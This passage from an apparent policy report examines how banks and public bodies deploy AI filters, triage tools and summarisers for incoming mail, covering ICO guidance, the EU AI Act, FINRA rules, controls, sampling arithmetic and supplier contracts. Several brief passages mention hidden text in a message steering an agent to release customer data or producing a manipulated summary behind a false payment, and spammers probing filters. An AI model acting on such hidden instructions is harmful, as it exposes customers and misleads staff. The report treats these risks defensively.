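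The effect must also be significant. In *What is ADM?* (2026), the ICO treats a hospital system that sorts patients by urgency without meaningful human involvement as automated decision-making, but says that using AI to summarise a meeting usually does not count. By analogy, the articles could cover a system that decides how soon a benefits office reads a message from a claimant who has no food, but they probably would not cover one that ranks a shop's customer questions about delivery times.

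It is harder to say whether the safeguards apply to spam filters, which neither ICO page discusses. Blocking most of these messages has no significant effect on anyone. However, the ICO advises an organisation to apply the safeguards to every decision unless it can confidently identify which people are seriously affected. An organisation cannot do that reliably if its filter has to infer from the message how much a block would matter. Taken literally, the advice would give many senders a right to challenge a block, which the ICO may not have intended.

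The ICO requires human involvement to come before a decision takes effect. If a claimant's urgent message waits in a queue for four days, the employee who then reads it cannot undo the delay. An organisation might argue that its employees take the real decisions because they eventually read every message, which is persuasive if the order of the messages makes little difference. The ICO also warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision is more likely to be wrong about whether a person was meaningfully involved.

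The ICO says occasional spot checks are not enough to count as human involvement, because no person is involved in the unchecked decisions. An organisation can use random checks to measure its filter's errors, but not to argue that a person took part in each decision.

These pages are draft guidance. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* says the final version should follow later in 2026, before a statutory code of practice. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The articles protect only individuals, so they do not help a company whose invoice goes missing. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London's local authorities, says that where the articles do not apply, wider data protection law may still require transparency and human review in many cases.

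### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. Under Article 50, providers of systems that interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the article has applied since 2 August 2026. A customer in the EU who writes to a bank's chatbot is therefore entitled to know that it is AI. The duty generally does not cover a filter, or a summariser that only employees use, because neither interacts with the sender.

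The Act sets stricter requirements, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, for uses it classifies as high-risk. The list includes systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances, or triage emergency patients. It does not include systems that rank ordinary complaints. The legislators thus recognised that ranking alone can be dangerous, but only where a short delay can be fatal.

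A recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act, gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example of a "narrow procedural task". A system that performs such a task can fall outside the high-risk class even when it is used in a listed area, provided that it does not profile people. A tool that sorts letters for a benefits office might qualify for this exemption, even though a sorting error can delay a payment that somebody needs for rent.

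The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July an amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. The new date for emergency triage and the other uses on this list is 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says other deadlines have moved to 2028. Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* says guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still in draft when the amendment appeared.

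### Financial supervision and public records

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms. Its 2026 report has a section on generative AI, but FINRA describes the report as a "library of information" for firms, so it creates no new rules. Firms must still apply existing rules to AI. DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) explains that firms should adapt their written supervisory procedures to the technology they use.

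Of the legal duties, record-keeping is the most useful to a customer. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms' use of GenAI*, notes that a chatbot's output may count as correspondence that the firm must review and retain. A customer could then establish what the chatbot had told her. But if a spam filter had blocked her email, the firm would have no answer to retain.

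The government records described earlier were published under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Its *Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central government to publish a record of any tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect them. The policy expressly includes triage tools and tools that process complaints. Its examples do not include spam filters, so a department could treat a filter that blocks complaints as ordinary security software, even though it arguably affects the public more than a tool that sorts complaints.

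The policy also covers a tool that summarises submissions for officials who will take decisions. It excludes a civil servant's occasional use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise a meeting. An official who asks Copilot to summarise one citizen's complaint falls between these two examples.

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* only recommends the standard for the wider public sector, so a local council can sort its residents' messages with AI without publishing anything under the standard. The standard also gives senders no right to appeal.

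### Controls and the failures they address

The rules leave most of the design to the deployer. The table lists the main controls, the failures they address and what supports each control.

| Failure | Control | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Staff know a setting is wrong but nobody changes it | A named owner | Judgement |
| A payment dispute waits in a general queue | A separate route for messages with legal effect | Bank examiners' findings |
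| A filter destroys a legitimate message | Quarantine instead of deletion | Court cases |
| Nobody counts the legitimate messages a filter blocks | Random checks | Statistical theory |
| A sender wrongly believes her message arrived | Notice to the sender | Judgement |
| A chatbot does not recognise a complaint | A way to reach a person | Customer complaints |
| Nobody can reconstruct what happened | Logs | Court cases and disclosed attacks |
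| The system stops working or returns nothing | A tested fallback | Judgement |
| A supplier changes the model without warning | Contract terms | Judgement |

General standards support several of these controls but don't specify the details. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard for managing AI systems, calls for assigned roles, event logs while a system is in use, and a way for outsiders to report harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) that people affected by a system be able to report problems and appeal its results. Such standards record what experts consider good practice, but they are not experimental evidence that it reduces errors.

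At the bank, the head of complaints could be the named owner with real authority over the filter, while the security team is responsible for malware checks. If the security team alone controlled the spam filter, it would hear about every attack that got through but might never hear about a lost complaint.

A bank could create **a separate route** for payment disputes by printing an email address on every statement and sending its messages straight to the disputes team. The bank would still scan them for malware, but no classifier would decide whether they were important. Its software would calculate the deadline from the time of arrival, whatever label the message received later. Some customers will write elsewhere, so the bank also needs a detector on its general mailbox that misses few disputes. Fraudsters will also find the address, so the employees who read its mail should not release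 money because of an email alone.

**Quarantine** preserves the message and the evidence, as Baron & Budd's spam folder did. Messages should be kept for longer than people are likely to take to complain. If a bank empties its quarantine after 30 days, a customer who asks about her email after six weeks will find no trace of it. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) tells organisations to address false positives from malware detection, including their effect on a system's availability. Its basic control for spam has no matching instruction about legitimate mail blocked by mistake.

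Letting people contact a human reviewer works only if the reviewer can open the original message and change the result. The ICO's conditions for meaningful human involvement are a reasonable test because they require the reviewer to have authority to alter the decision and to understand the system's limits.

**A fallback** has to cover partial failures as well as complete ones, as the Foreign Office's does for emails that trigger Microsoft's content filter. If a model supplier's service stops, the deployer can queue messages in order of arrival. If the deployer's own mail server cannot accept messages, it should report a temporary failure. Under Klensin's specification of SMTP, the sending server should then keep trying, generally for at least four or five days. The deployer should rehearse the fallback, because employees who have relied on AI sorting for a year may no longer have a procedure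 for working without it.

### How many blocked messages to check

Suppose an organisation blocks 20,000 messages in a month, and an employee reads 300 of them chosen at random. None is legitimate. If p is the share of all blocked messages that are legitimate, the chance of this result is:

(1 − p)^300

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.01, so the organisation can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of its blocked messages are legitimate. But 1% of the 20,000 messages blocked each month is 200, so there could still be a serious problem even if the sample contained no errors.

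If the employee finds one legitimate message, the best estimate is about 67 a month and the upper bound rises to about 315. To reduce the bound to 20 a month, she would have to read about 3,000 messages and find none. At 15 seconds each, that would take twelve and a half hours, compared with 75 minutes for 300. The organisation could instead combine ten monthly samples of 300, but only if neither the filter nor the mail changed much in that time, which is not safe to assume because spammers often change their messages.

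The bound also holds only if the employee recognises every legitimate message she reads. If she overlooks one in five, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.25%, or 250 messages a month.

Random checks are poor at finding rare but important messages. If the 20,000 blocked messages include two court orders, a random sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of containing either. The organisation should also search all its blocked mail for the addresses of known customers, courts and regulators. Because this search leaves out unfamiliar senders, it cannot measure the overall error rate, so the random sample is still needed.

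Neither method works on messages the server has refused or deleted, because nothing remains to read. For those, the organisation can send itself realistic test messages from outside addresses. It can apply the same arithmetic to messages a classifier has marked "no reply needed".

### Telling senders without helping attackers

If a bank tells a customer that it has not processed her email, she can telephone instead. Security staff object that the same notice would show attackers which messages the filter blocks. Lowd and Meek's tests support this objection, because a spammer who could see which messages arrived needed to add far fewer words to get past a filter than one who could not.

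How much a notice helps an attacker depends on who receives it and what it contains. The bank could notify only senders whose message passes DMARC and whose address matches a customer's record. A spammer would then need a customer's email account before he could test anything. The bank could also limit the number of notices to each address and give no reason for the block. For example:

"We could not process your message of 4 March. Please call the number on your card."

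A notice telling a customer that the filter blocked their message should contain no link, because fraudsters will imitate it. An attacker who controls many customers' accounts could also use these notices to test which messages the filter blocks. At a bank, that risk is probably smaller than the risk of leaving real customers to believe that a dispute has begun. A small charity that receives mostly newsletters might reasonably decide not to send notices.

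This solution excludes first-time writers and people using a new address. UK law on automated decisions by the police suggests an alternative. Under the 2025 Act, a police force can withhold information about a decision when necessary to avoid prejudicing the prevention of crime, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A bank could voluntarily adopt the same principle and have an employee check the message when it considers notifying the sender too risky.

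An organisation can also acknowledge the messages that do arrive, as Regulation Z already requires for most billing disputes. A customer who expects a reference number within a day can call if none comes. However, the customer has to notice that the acknowledgement is missing, and an attacker learns just as much from its absence. Nobody appears to have measured how many lost messages either kind of notice recovers.

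### Logs, contracts and insurance

In *GenAI*, FINRA suggests that firms may store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. For an AI intermediary, the log should also contain the original message (including any hidden text), the label or summary the system produced, and every tool it called. It should also record whether and when an employee opened the original message. An investigator could then establish whether the employee paid a false invoice after reading a manipulated summary.

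These logs create another copy of private correspondence that can leak. The bank should restrict access to them and set a date for deleting them. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Six months is also a sensible starting point for payment disputes, since a customer may have 60 days to complain and the bank up to 90 to investigate.

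Many deployers cannot produce such a log unless their supplier cooperates, so they need to settle this in the contract. A useful contract would oblige the supplier to:

- give notice before it changes the model or its default thresholds;
- report false positives as well as detected attacks;
- preserve blocked messages and logs when a dispute begins;
- disclose security flaws promptly;
- bear part of a loss that its own changes or false claims caused.

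Notice of changes gives the deployer time to run its test messages on the new version. Without notice, last year's accuracy figure may describe a model no longer in use. The UK transparency policy advises public bodies to tell suppliers during procurement what they will have to publish. Mondaq's *FINRA's Annual Guidance Spotlights AI and Cyber Risk Management and Governance* adds a confidentiality term that would forbid suppliers from putting sensitive data into open-source AI tools.

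A small landlord that cannot negotiate these terms can still compare products before buying and keep urgent repair requests out of a system whose supplier will not say when the model changes.

Insurance can pay for some of the losses that remain, but it cannot restore a missed deadline. Coverage may also depend on what caused the loss. An insurer that covers hacking might pay if hidden text made an agent release customers' data, but refuse if an ordinary filter blocked a complaint without any attack. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A deployer should therefore ask its insurer about both attacks and filtering errors before it gives an AI system control of its mail.
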